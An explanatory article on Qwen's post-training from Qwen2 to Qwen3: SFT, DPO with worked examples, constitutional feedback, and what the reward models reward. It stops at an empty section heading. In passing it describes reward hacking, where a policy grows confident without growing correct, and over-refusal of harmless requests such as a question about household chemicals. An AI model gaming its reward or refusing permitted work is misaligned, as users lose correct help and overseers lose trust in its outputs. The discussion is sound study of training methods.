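# Qwen post-training from Qwen2 to Qwen3 and the criteria its reward models encode

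## What post-training is, and the three Qwen generations

Qwen is a family of large language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The team that trains Qwen is part of Alibaba Cloud, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2024). Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, the billions of numbers a network learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download these models, run them and train them further.

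Outside groups also train Qwen models further. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for AI agents that carry out long searches, starts with a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters (the individual weights) and uses about 1,800 GPU-hours of further training. *TRACE* (2026) trains a larger Qwen3.5 model to track down root causes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, uses Qwen3.5 as the main model family for one of its parts. According to Alibaba (2026), the International Olympic Committee's first system to use a large language model, introduced for the Milano Cortina games, also runs on Qwen.

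Someone who starts from a finished Qwen assistant therefore starts from Alibaba's judgement of what a good answer looks like. The Qwen team also builds on its own models, so a preference that one generation picks up can pass to the next. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using Qwen2 models to score and filter the new generation's training data, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using a Qwen2.5 model to grade answers during training.

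### From text predictor to assistant

A user might ask a model, "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean the bathroom? Answer in two sentences." The right reply is no, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

Pre-training gives a model its command of language and much of its knowledge of the world. It adjusts the model's weights to predict each next token a little better across an enormous body of text (about 7 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for most of the Qwen2 models). After pre-training alone, a model might answer the bleach question, or it might just as well continue with four more cleaning questions, as on a forum page, because that is also a likely continuation.

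Post-training is the training after pre-training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. It can take much less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in the plain-language overview *Large Language Models*, gives the figures for GPT-3 and for InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI made from it. Pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation). The two main steps of post-training took 4.9 and 60, together less than 2% of the pre-training figure.

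At Qwen, pre-training and post-training overlap a little. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) describes mixing instruction data into pre-training. For Qwen3, the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text by educational value, subject and safety to help filter and combine the data. Some selection for values may therefore happen before post-training starts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The trainers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate those responses. For the bleach question, the example might read: "No, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas, which can damage your lungs. Use one or the other, and rinse the surface well in between." After enough such examples, the model answers questions instead of extending them. But imitation is limited because each example shows one good answer, not which other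 answers would be nearly as good or far worse.

A preference pair supplies that comparison. It consists of two responses to one prompt, with the better one marked. If the alternative to the answer above is a friendly five-paragraph essay that also warns about the gas, a labeller who cares about the two-sentence limit will mark the short answer as better. The same answer will also win against a cheerful two-sentence reply that recommends the mixture, but this time because it is correct, which matters much more than its length. The mark is identical in both cases, so it doesn't show why the labeller preferred the answer.

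From many such pairs, the trainers can build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the labellers' choices. It gives any response a single score, including responses that no person has read. Like the labellers' choices, the score comes without a reason. A low score for an answer about bleach could mean that the answer is false, dangerous, or just too long.

When a task has a checkable result, trainers can instead use a verifier, a program or answer key that tests whether a response is correct or obeys a stated constraint. A few lines of code can count the sentences in the bleach answer exactly, but this check would also pass the reply that recommends the mixture, since that reply also has two sentences. An answer key containing "no" would catch the error but would not measure tone or usefulness. Verifiers can be very effective on tasks they can check. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero,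 a model from another Chinese company, whose developers rewarded only correct answers and correct format. Its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its developers described tasks without reliable evaluation as an open problem for the method, and most questions about harm or fairness are such tasks.

Researchers use scores and pairs to train the model that answers, which they call the policy. There are two broad ways to do this. Offline training uses responses collected beforehand, so the policy trains on the bleach pair even if it would now reply differently. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the offline method in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, trains the policy directly on such pairs. It makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, without using a reward model's score during the update.

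Online training uses responses that the policy generates during training. The policy answers the bleach question several times, a reward model or verifier scores the answers, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. This is reinforcement learning (RL). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the version that Alibaba adopted with Qwen2.5, compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Online training corrects the policy's current mistakes, which a file of old pairs may not contain. It also depends more on accurate scoring. If the reward model scores a confident tone too highly, the policy can become more confident without becoming more correct, which researchers call reward hacking.

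### The three recipes and what has followed them

Alibaba released Qwen2 on 7 June 2024, according to Willison. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The smaller ones were released under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, while the 72-billion-parameter model remained under Alibaba's own licence. The Qwen2.5 report, published in December 2024, describes seven open sizes and two further models available only as a hosted service. Pre-training data had grown to 18 trillion tokens. Alibaba announced Qwen3 in April 2025, according to The Decoder, and published the technical report that May. Qwen3 doubled the pre-training data to about 36 trillion tokens. Its models had up to 235 billion parameters and were all released under Apache 2.0.

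Alibaba has released newer models since these three generations. Qwen3.5 came out on 16 February 2026, and in November of that year *What Broke & Why* still listed its technical report as forthcoming. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, followed on 3 August 2026, the date of Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). Alibaba released its weights late on 12 August, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (2026). Until then, Alibaba had kept its biggest "Max" models closed while releasing the weights of the rest. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, traced this practice back to the first Qwen generation.

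Alibaba did not keep releasing the weights of its top models. It previewed Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and launched it with closed weights on 16 November, Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The company promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle as *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). By contrast, the Qwen team described the post-training of Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 stage by stage, so we can use those older accounts to examine what the training rewards.

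| Generation | Post-training stages, in order |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | SFT → offline DPO → online DPO |
| Qwen2.5 | SFT → offline DPO → online GRPO |
| Qwen3 (flagship models) | reasoning cold start → reasoning RL → thinking-mode fusion → General RL |

The reports use somewhat different names for DPO. The Qwen2 Technical Report classes both of its DPO stages as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the online stage uses a reward model, which picks the best and worst of several newly generated responses to form a new pair. The Qwen2.5 Technical Report calls its DPO stage "offline RL", although the policy trains on prepared pairs and receives no scores.

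The Qwen3 row looks different because Alibaba wanted a model that could write out its reasoning before it answers, which Qwen3 does in thinking mode. The first two stages build this ability. The reasoning cold start is a short round of SFT on worked solutions, and reasoning RL then rewards the policy on problems that a verifier can check. Thinking-mode fusion teaches the same model to answer without written reasoning when the user prefers. General RL covers more than 20 kinds of task with several types of reward. Only two of the eight Qwen3 models went through all four stages. Alibaba trained the other six by strong-to-weak distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the outputs of a larger one.

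### Two kinds of criteria

Labelling criteria are the written standards for deciding which response in a pair is better. For Qwen2.5, the team lists truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. Debiasing means that answers should be free from bias over such things as gender, race, nationality and politics.

Truthfulness, harmlessness and debiasing are value-laden criteria, which concern what an assistant owes its users and other people, whether or not the user asked for it. Helpfulness, conciseness and relevance are quality and format criteria, which concern how well a response does what the user asked. Style, instruction following and format following, which are among the targets of Qwen3's General RL, also belong to this second group.

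The bleach question involves both kinds. Keeping to two sentences follows the instructions, leaving out the history of household chlorine keeps the answer concise, and warning about the gas serves harmlessness. Debiasing is barely relevant. The two kinds can also conflict. A model that refused to discuss household chemicals at all would be unlikely to recommend the mixture, but it would fail a person with a sensible question. Refusing a harmless request in this way is called over-refusal.

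Truthfulness is hard to classify because it depends on competence as well as values. A model may recommend the mixture because it does not know the chemistry, or because its training favoured agreeable replies over accurate ones, and the answer would look the same in both cases. More knowledge would fix the first problem without any change in what the training rewards. The Qwen2.5 report lists "factuality" with reasoning and instruction following, as an ability that a reward model struggles to assess and that the offline stage should therefore develop. It also lists "truthfulness" with harmlessness and debiasing, among the qualities that the reward model can detect in the online stage. The Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 reports both include TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, among the general tests for models that have not yet gone through post-training. This placement makes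 more sense if the test measures knowledge than if it measures values instilled during post-training.

Results from InstructGPT give a practical reason to keep the three value-laden criteria separate. In the study that Türkoğlu summarises, unsupported additions to summaries and document-based answers fell from 41% to 21% with training on human preferences. Toxic output fell only when the model was prompted to be respectful, and two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. The preferences came from about 40 labellers, mostly English speakers, and do not represent users in general. InstructGPT is also an older model from a different company, so the figures do not carry over to Qwen, but they make it risky to assume that a model with a better truthfulness score has also improved on harm or bias.

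Alibaba has not published how much weight truthfulness, harmlessness and freedom from bias carry in Qwen's training relative to instruction following, format and style. The Qwen2.5 report lists six criteria without ranking them, and a reward model trained on preference pairs need not contain an explicit weight for any of them. Whatever weight a criterion has comes from the labellers' choices when criteria conflict, as when a correct but dull answer about bleach is paired with a charming but slightly wrong one. If one answer is true, safe and brief and the other is false, dangerous and rambling, the labellers' choice reveals nothing about the relative weights, because the first answer is better on every criterion. Knowing how often criteria conflicted in Alibaba's data, and which answers the labellers chose, would nearly be enough to determine the weights. Without those records, the evidence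 is indirect: how the training works, what data went into it, what Alibaba chose to test, and how the released models behave.

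## How Qwen2 made its training data, including data from written principles

The Qwen team (Yang and colleagues) wanted to post-train Qwen2 with as little human labelling as possible. They cite *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey that some of them co-wrote, for this approach. They needed demonstrations (instructions with one good response each) for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. Human annotators helped make some of both, and language models then generated many more for code, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, role-play and safety.

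### Choosing instructions and ranking answers

The team started from a large collection of instructions, or user requests, and ran them through InsTag, a tool that labels each request with the intentions behind it. Lu, Yuan and colleagues built the tool (*#InsTag*, 2023) by asking ChatGPT to tag requests without a fixed list. ChatGPT produced over 100,000 tags, many of them variants of one another, such as "information request" and "request for information". The researchers dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times and merged the duplicates, leaving about 6,600.

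The tags gave Lu and colleagues two simple measures of a dataset. Diversity is the share of all tags that the dataset covers, and complexity is the average number of tags per request. A request for a script that also specifies the output format and error handling counts as more complex than a plain request for a script because it gets more tags. From a pool of about 306,000 examples, they picked 6,000 that had many tags each and together covered every tag. A model trained on these scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. This was slightly higher than the 6.39 scored by a comparable model trained on about 125,000 examples. But both measures describe only the requests, so a dataset could do well on both even if every response in it were false.

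For Qwen2, people corrected the tags. The team then selected instructions based on tag diversity, semantic richness, complexity and completeness of intent. None of these criteria specifically favours requests that test honesty, safety or fairness. Such requests can still be selected because they increase tag diversity, but only if the original collection contains them.

Next, Qwen models made the instructions harder by adding constraints. As an invented example, "Explain how vaccines work" might become "Explain how vaccines work to a ten-year-old in under 100 words, without using the word 'virus'." A correct answer relies on the same facts but must also meet three new requirements.

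Qwen models of several sizes then answered each instruction, and human annotators ranked the answers. The best answer had to meet "established criteria" and could serve as a demonstration, while the ranking supplied preference pairs. This is the only step in Qwen2's data construction where Yang and colleagues describe people comparing answers, so it is where annotators might have had to choose between a correct answer and a more charming one that was wrong. The paper does not state the criteria or the number of annotators or rankings.

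### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics needs less human judgement. A model writes several solutions to each problem, and the team keeps those that reach the right answer by reasoning that a model rates as sound. The team uses these as demonstrations, and also makes preference pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. This method, called rejection sampling, always favours the correct answer, but it rewards truthfulness only in the sense of getting the answer right, and doesn't teach a model to admit that it can't solve a problem.

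For code, models write a solution and test cases, and a computer runs the solution against the tests. The team calls this execution feedback and also applied it to ordinary instructions that a program can check. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe the method in detail in *Self-play with Execution Feedback* and state that the team used it for the released Qwen2 assistants.

One of their examples is an instruction to keep the response under twenty words "without sacrificing clarity". The user's message is "Let's play a game shall we?" A model wrote this function to check the response:

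```python
def evaluate(response: str) -> bool:
    return len(response.split()) <= 20 and len(response) > 0
```

The function splits the response at spaces, counts the pieces and returns "true" if there are no more than twenty. The published response, which agrees to play and asks which game the user has in mind, has 18 words and passes. A 30-word response would fail, and the two could form a preference pair with the shorter marked as better. The function is slightly wrong because it also accepts exactly twenty words, and it doesn't test clarity.

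Dong and colleagues catch bad checks in several ways. For each instruction, a model writes many checking functions and many test cases, and the researchers keep a function only if it gets more than half of the test cases right. A model then translates each function back into an instruction, and the researchers discard any that contradict the original (about 15%). They then attach real user messages to the instructions, generate responses and run the checks. A model scores how well each response answers the message, and they discard anything below 8 out of 10. In their experiment with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, this reduced about 123,000 raw examples to 10,000 for SFT and 4,000 preference pairs.

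Some errors still got through. One function, meant to check that a five-line poem rhymes AABBA, instead checks whether the last characters of the lines follow the pattern AAABB. The published poem passes only because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops.

The method's prompt for generating new instructions specifies rules about format and excludes rules about style. Its prompt for scoring responses includes a warning that a response "may not be helpful", because it has to obey the instruction strictly. So the part of Qwen2's data construction that we know most about trains format following, even at some loss of helpfulness. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, the largest Qwen2 assistant followed 77.6% of prompts under strict scoring, about the same as the 77.3% of Meta's Llama-3-70B. But the 7-billion-parameter version followed only 54.7%, far below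 Llama-3-8B's 72.1%.

No program can check whether a story is good, and annotators without training struggle to write one, so the team collected literary works in the public domain and had models write instructions that each work could serve as a response to. For role-play, it took character profiles from sources such as Wikipedia and had models write matching instructions and responses. A good answer here reads like the original author or stays faithful to the character, even if the character is a villain who lies.

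### Constitutional feedback

For safety and values, the team compiled a "constitution dataset" of written principles to follow and to avoid. It used the dataset to prompt models for responses that complied with the principles and responses that deviated from them. These responses then served as "a reference for demonstration and preference data". Yang and colleagues describe the method in four sentences and do not specify whether the responses went straight into training or only guided the making of the final examples.

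Alibaba has published no examples, so this one is invented. Suppose the principle is "Judge job applicants by their record, not their sex", and a user writes: "I have two applicants for site manager, a man with four years' experience and a woman with nine. Whom should I interview first?" A model told to follow the principle writes: "The woman, because she has more than twice the experience, but ask both about the size of the sites they have run." A model told to break it writes: "The man, because building crews don't listen to women." The first answer can become a demonstration, and the two answers make a preference pair. Nobody has to compare them, because the prompt behind each answer already determines which one is better.

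This makes labelling easy, but the labels are only as reliable as the model's instruction-following. A model that already avoids sexist advice might write a reasonable answer whether it is told to comply or to deviate, and the label would then be close to random. The pair also gives little information about priorities, since the complying answer is both fairer and more useful. A pair in which the complying answer refuses a request and the deviating answer fulfils it would set safety against helpfulness, but we don't know how many of Qwen2's pairs were like that.

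### How this differs from Constitutional AI

The Qwen team cites *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), as the source of the idea. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then asked the model to criticise each answer using a written principle and to rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The rewritten answer advises against doing so because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers collected four revisions per prompt, each based on one of 16 principles chosen at random, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on these revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

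In the second phase, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model compared them using a principle from a second set of 16 and selected the less harmful answer. Under one principle, the better answer is the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these AI choices and about 135,000 human choices about helpfulness, then used that model for reinforcement learning.

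| Step | Bai and colleagues | Qwen2, according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | 16 for each phase, published | Principles to follow and to avoid, unpublished |
| Model criticises its own answer | Yes | Not reported |
| Model revises its answer | Yes, four times per prompt | Not reported |
| Model writes answers that comply or deviate on purpose | No | Yes |
| Model compares two answers under a principle | Yes | Not reported |
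| Human labels | For helpfulness only | Human rankings elsewhere in the data, with unstated criteria |

The lack of self-critique may not matter much. Bai and colleagues found that critiques made revisions less harmful in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. The comparison step matters more because it determines where the label comes from. In Constitutional AI, a model reads the two answers and judges them, whereas in Qwen2, as far as we know, the label depends on what the model was supposed to write.

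Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) compared these two ways of labelling in *RLCD*. They generated one answer with a prompt for a harmless response and another with a prompt for a harmful response, and marked the first as better. They argued that two answers to the same prompt are often so alike that a model's choice between them is mostly noise. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, GPT-4 found the assistant trained on contrasting prompts less harmful than the one trained on a model's choices in 85% of comparisons. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the figure fell to 60%, probably because the larger model was better at judging.

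Reward models in the same study, however, were barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. Those trained on contrasting prompts matched people's judgement of which answer was less harmful only 52% of the time at the smaller size and 56% at the larger. Those trained on AI comparisons did worse than guessing. The models were early and much weaker than the largest Qwen2, but the result suggests that clear labels do not guarantee a reward model that matches people's judgement of harm. Yang, Klein and colleagues also recommend keeping the two prompts as similar as possible. Otherwise the answers may also differ in length or tone, and training may reward those differences instead of adherence to the principle.

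Xiang, Yu and colleagues at Alibaba, some of whom had worked on Qwen2, later studied the same technique in *Self-Steering Optimization* (2024). They had a Qwen2.5 model write a good and a bad principle for each request. When a user wanted three similes put in order, the good principle called for a direct answer with the reasoning explained, and the bad one called for a generic response that ignored the task. The researchers point out that a reasonably well-trained model would hardly ever give the bad answer unprompted, so training it to avoid that answer teaches it little. They therefore trained a separate generator whose bad answers were closer to what the model would normally write.

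Both versions improved general quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with reference answers, a fine-tuned Qwen2 model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 20.1% to 37.7% with the plain method and to 43.0% with the improved one. Safety showed no similar gain. On the safety part of a standard test, reward models trained on the plain and improved pairs scored 77.2 and 77.4, while one trained on UltraFeedback, an existing annotated dataset, scored 79.2. The researchers credit gains on other tests to principles about logic and helpfulness, so these results don't measure how well principles written for safety would work.

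### What Alibaba has not disclosed, and what replications add

Alibaba has not published Qwen2's principles, how many there are, who wrote them or what share of the data came from them. This gives up one of the main advantages of the original method. Bai and colleagues argued for a short list of principles because anyone can read it, while no one can summarise what a model learns from tens of thousands of human labels. They also pointed out that developers always choose some principles, even if these remain hidden. Qwen2's version saves human labelling work, but outsiders learn no more about the model's values than they would if it had been trained on private human labels.

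The exact wording of Qwen2's principles probably mattered. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) found that the one instruction to "do what's best for humanity" worked adequately only in a model with 175 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the largest Qwen2. Newer models may need less guidance. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, adds that AI feedback tends to be consistent but biased, so a flaw in the principles readily carries over into the trained model. Even the list of principles would not be enough to show how Qwen2 behaves, because whether a model follows its principles after training has to be tested separately, as in the *C3AI* (2025) framework.

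This kind of training may also have worse side effects in smaller models. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated Anthropic's method with Llama 3-8B, which is close in size to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. After basic instruction training, the model answered harmful questions, then criticised and revised its answers using Anthropic's published principles. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of these conversations. GPT-4o then chose the less harmful of two new answers to each question, and Zhang used 5,000 of these pairs for DPO, which Qwen2 also uses.

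The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because of lower scores in the second turn of the conversations. Zhang attributes the drop to the model declining some toxic questions, but MT-Bench covers subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, so a general loss of quality seems more likely. The model had also begun to repeat polite closing sentences, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers used for training.

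Zhang concludes that a model can improve itself in this way only once it is large enough. The experiment cannot show this, because it tested only one size of model and better cleaning could have removed the emojis. Qwen2 may have avoided this problem, since its team reports no chain of self-revisions. But Bai and colleagues' large model also developed faults when they trained it for too long. It became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, which suggests that a model's tone, like its safety, can depend on the principles.

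### The supervised fine-tuning set

For SFT, Yang and colleagues assembled more than 500,000 examples and trained the models on them for two epochs. They say the examples cover instruction following, coding, mathematics, logical reasoning, role-playing, multilingualism and safety. They don't list truthfulness or freedom from bias, although correct solutions in mathematics and code teach a kind of truthfulness, and the safety examples may include some about bias.

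Each skill's influence depends on how many examples it has and how long they are, and Alibaba has published no breakdown by skill. Safety, one of the seven skills, could account for a third of the examples or for one in a hundred.

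## Training on fixed preference pairs in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

Both generations used DPO after SFT. Before DPO was introduced, developers usually trained a reward model on preference pairs and then used its scores for reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a single loss function can replace both steps. A loss function measures how badly a model does on its training data, and training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss.

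### The DPO loss, with an example

For one preference pair, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better response and $y_l$ the worse one.
- $r(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the ratio of the two probabilities defined next. It is above 1 if training has made response $y$ more likely.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to the prompt.
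- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the policy close to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

This example uses the bleach question again, with invented numbers. After SFT, the model gives the correct two-sentence answer a probability of 10%, the five-paragraph essay 40%, and all other answers combined 50%. Real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller, but only the ratios matter. The short answer is the better one, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

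| | Short answer | Essay | Difference in brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0.693 |
| After DPO, outcome A | 20% | 20% | 1.386 | 0.626 |
| After DPO, outcome B | 5% | 5% | 1.386 | 0.626 |

Before DPO, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. In outcome A, the short answer has become twice as likely and the essay half as likely. The logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693, which differ by 1.386. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

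Outcome B has the same loss, although the short answer has become less likely. The essay's probability has fallen even more, and 90% of the probability now belongs to answers that nobody compared. DPO widens the gap between two responses, but it doesn't guarantee that the better one becomes more likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) found that at least 96% of the gap in a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters came from making the worse responses less likely, while the better ones stayed about as likely as before. This happened even though Yuan had added a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the better response likely.

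Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a pair affects the model's weights more if the policy, compared with the reference model, has moved towards the worse response. The pair's subject makes no difference, so a pair about poisonous gas has the same weighting as one about a word limit if the policy orders both equally badly. How much the policy learns about harm from DPO therefore depends heavily on how many of the pairs involve harm.

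### Qwen2's two rounds of DPO

Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2 on preference pairs compiled beforehand. In the online stage, they sampled several responses to each prompt from the current policy and scored them with a reward model. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new pair for DPO. They then repeated the process with the updated policy. They have not published the number of responses per prompt, the number of rounds, the value of $\beta$ or the criteria behind the reward model.

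Suppose the policy writes four answers about bleach, and the reward model scores them 2.1, 1.8, 0.4 and −3.0. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair, and training discards the other two. If the scores were 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00, the first and last answers would still form a pair, although the difference might be noise. DPO does not use the size of the gap, so both pairs count as equally clear judgements.

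The online stage can also train only on differences among the policy's own responses. If all four answers warn about the gas, the best and worst will differ in something else, such as length or tone, and the model will learn that difference instead. Qwen2's SFT examples already covered safety, so this may have happened often with ordinary prompts. Prompts that tend to elicit harmful answers would produce pairs more useful for safety training, but we don't know how many of them the team included.

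### Qwen2.5's larger supervised set

For Qwen2.5, the team doubled the SFT set to over 1 million examples, though the post-training overview in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the figure as "millions". The report lists nine improvements, covering eight areas and a filter for responses.

| Area | What the team added or checked |
|---|---|
| Long responses | Answers of up to 8,192 tokens, with model-written requests to match existing long texts |
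| Mathematics | Step-by-step solutions, checked with a reward model and annotated answers |
| Coding | Examples in nearly 40 programming languages, checked with automated tests |
| Instruction following | Responses that pass model-written checking programs |
| Structured data | Questions about tables, fact verification and error correction |
| Logical reasoning | 70,000 new questions, minus those with wrong answers or flawed reasoning |
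| Transfer between languages | Translated instructions, with a check that responses keep the original meaning |
| System prompts | Hundreds of different standing instructions, to make behaviour more consistent |

None of the eight listed improvements concerns safety or freedom from bias. Fact verification comes closest to a value-laden criterion, but the team includes it as a structured-data task. The list covers only improvements over Qwen2, not the whole dataset. Safety was one of the seven skills in Qwen2's SFT data, and the team may have kept those examples. The translated data could also carry over cautious or biased answers from the original language, because the check is whether the translation keeps the original meaning.

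The ninth improvement is a filter. A critic model and a group of cooperating models score each response, and the team keeps only those that every system rates flawless, so any one system can reject a response. If one of them checks for harm, the filter removes harmful responses however well written they are, whereas a weighted average might let good style make up for the harm. The team has not published what the systems check. Filtering also can't add missing examples, so if few prompts raise questions of harm or fairness, few of the remaining examples will teach the model how to handle them.

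### Qwen2.5's 150,000 checked pairs

The team then ran offline DPO on mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning. It had the SFT model answer new questions several times, then checked the responses by matching them against known answers or using execution feedback, as it had for the SFT data. Each pair used a response that passed as the preferred answer and one that failed as the rejected answer. People and automated systems also reviewed the data. The team trained on about 150,000 pairs for one epoch (a single pass through the data).

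Alibaba uses a separate offline stage for these tasks because they have standard answers but are hard for a reward model to judge. If a long, confident solution to an equation contains one wrong sign, the reward model may miss the error, but checking it against an answer key will reveal it. Preparing the pairs in advance also leaves time to run tests and review doubtful cases. The team says the signals should be "both learnable and reliable".

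The team used the more reliable labels where it could get them, mostly for tests of competence. It left harmlessness and debiasing to the online stage, where their influence depends on a reward model's scores. No answer key can settle whether a reply about immigration is fair, so this choice doesn't necessarily mean Alibaba cares less about these criteria. But the reward model's mistakes on them are less likely to be caught by an independent check.

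Truthfulness does not clearly belong to one stage or the other. The overview names factuality as an offline target, but the detailed description lists only the four subjects above. The team may have included factual questions with known answers without mentioning them, or it may have used "factuality" to mean correct solutions. In the second case, the 150,000 pairs would teach the model to get a sum right but not to avoid inventing a quotation.

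### The Online Merging Optimizer

Training on preferences can make a model worse at things it could already do, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. To reduce it, the Qwen team used its own method in both generations, described by Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. An optimizer is the rule that turns the training loss into a change to each weight, and the usual one is AdamW.

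The method grew out of model merging, which combines the weights of two models. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) had found averaging promising as a way to recover lost abilities. When Lu and colleagues merged a model from before DPO with one from after it, however, the result often lost some of what DPO had gained. On the Qwen1.5 model with 7 billion parameters, simple averaging lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 1.65 points, more than the 0.95 that DPO had added. They therefore merged a little at every training step instead of once at the end. In the version that worked best, OnDARE, the rule is:

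$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$ are the weights before and after the step, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change an ordinary optimizer would make. $\tau$ is the total change that SFT made to the pre-trained model. $F$ keeps a random selection of the entries and sets the rest to zero, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the SFT change to mix in. Each step therefore follows the preference data and also moves the weights slightly further in the direction of SFT.

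Each push is very gentle, and the effect builds up over many steps. Suppose SFT raised one weight by 0.01, and DPO would now lower it by 0.0000005. If $\alpha$ is 0.0000005, the best value in one of the experiments, and $F$ keeps both entries, the merge cancels about 1% of that decrease.

The optimizer therefore tends to preserve whatever SFT taught. The Qwen2.5 report mentions this optimizer only for the offline stage, whose preference pairs cover mathematics, code, logic and instruction following. It could therefore have helped preserve safe behaviour from SFT, as well as skills such as translation, but no published experiment tests this.

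Lu and colleagues tested the method on three models, using about 61,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had ranked. The table gives two scores for each model before DPO, after DPO with AdamW and after DPO with OnDARE. The first score is an average over 12 benchmarks, and the second is from MT-Bench.

| Model | Before DPO | AdamW | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | 41.8 / 4.37 | 41.8 / 4.59 | 42.3 / 4.83 |
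| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 57.3 / 6.97 | 58.4 / 7.18 | 59.5 / 7.30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 57.7 / 7.97 | 58.0 / 8.04 | 59.3 / 8.23 |

OnDARE did better than AdamW on both measures for all three models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points on the benchmark average. But training with AdamW had not lowered that average, only the scores in some categories. The smallest model, for example, fell from 70.8 to 67.5 on tasks that require using tools as an agent. OnDARE's advantage also depended on the training method. With IPO, a variant of DPO, OnDARE averaged 57.0 on the benchmarks and AdamW averaged 58.1.

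The trade-off was larger when the researchers loosened the restraints on training. With very little merging, the smallest model's MT-Bench score rose to 4.85, but its benchmark average fell to 39.2, below its starting value. In another test, on the 7-billion-parameter model, they reduced $\beta$ to 0.001, which lets the policy drift far from the reference model. With AdamW, even the MT-Bench score fell to 6.25, while a second version of the merging optimizer kept it above 6.9.

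The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, instruction following, reading, knowledge, agent tasks and unwanted switching between languages, but not harm or bias. So we know that the optimizer can protect skills, but not how it affects a model's safety.

### Later evidence on the alignment tax

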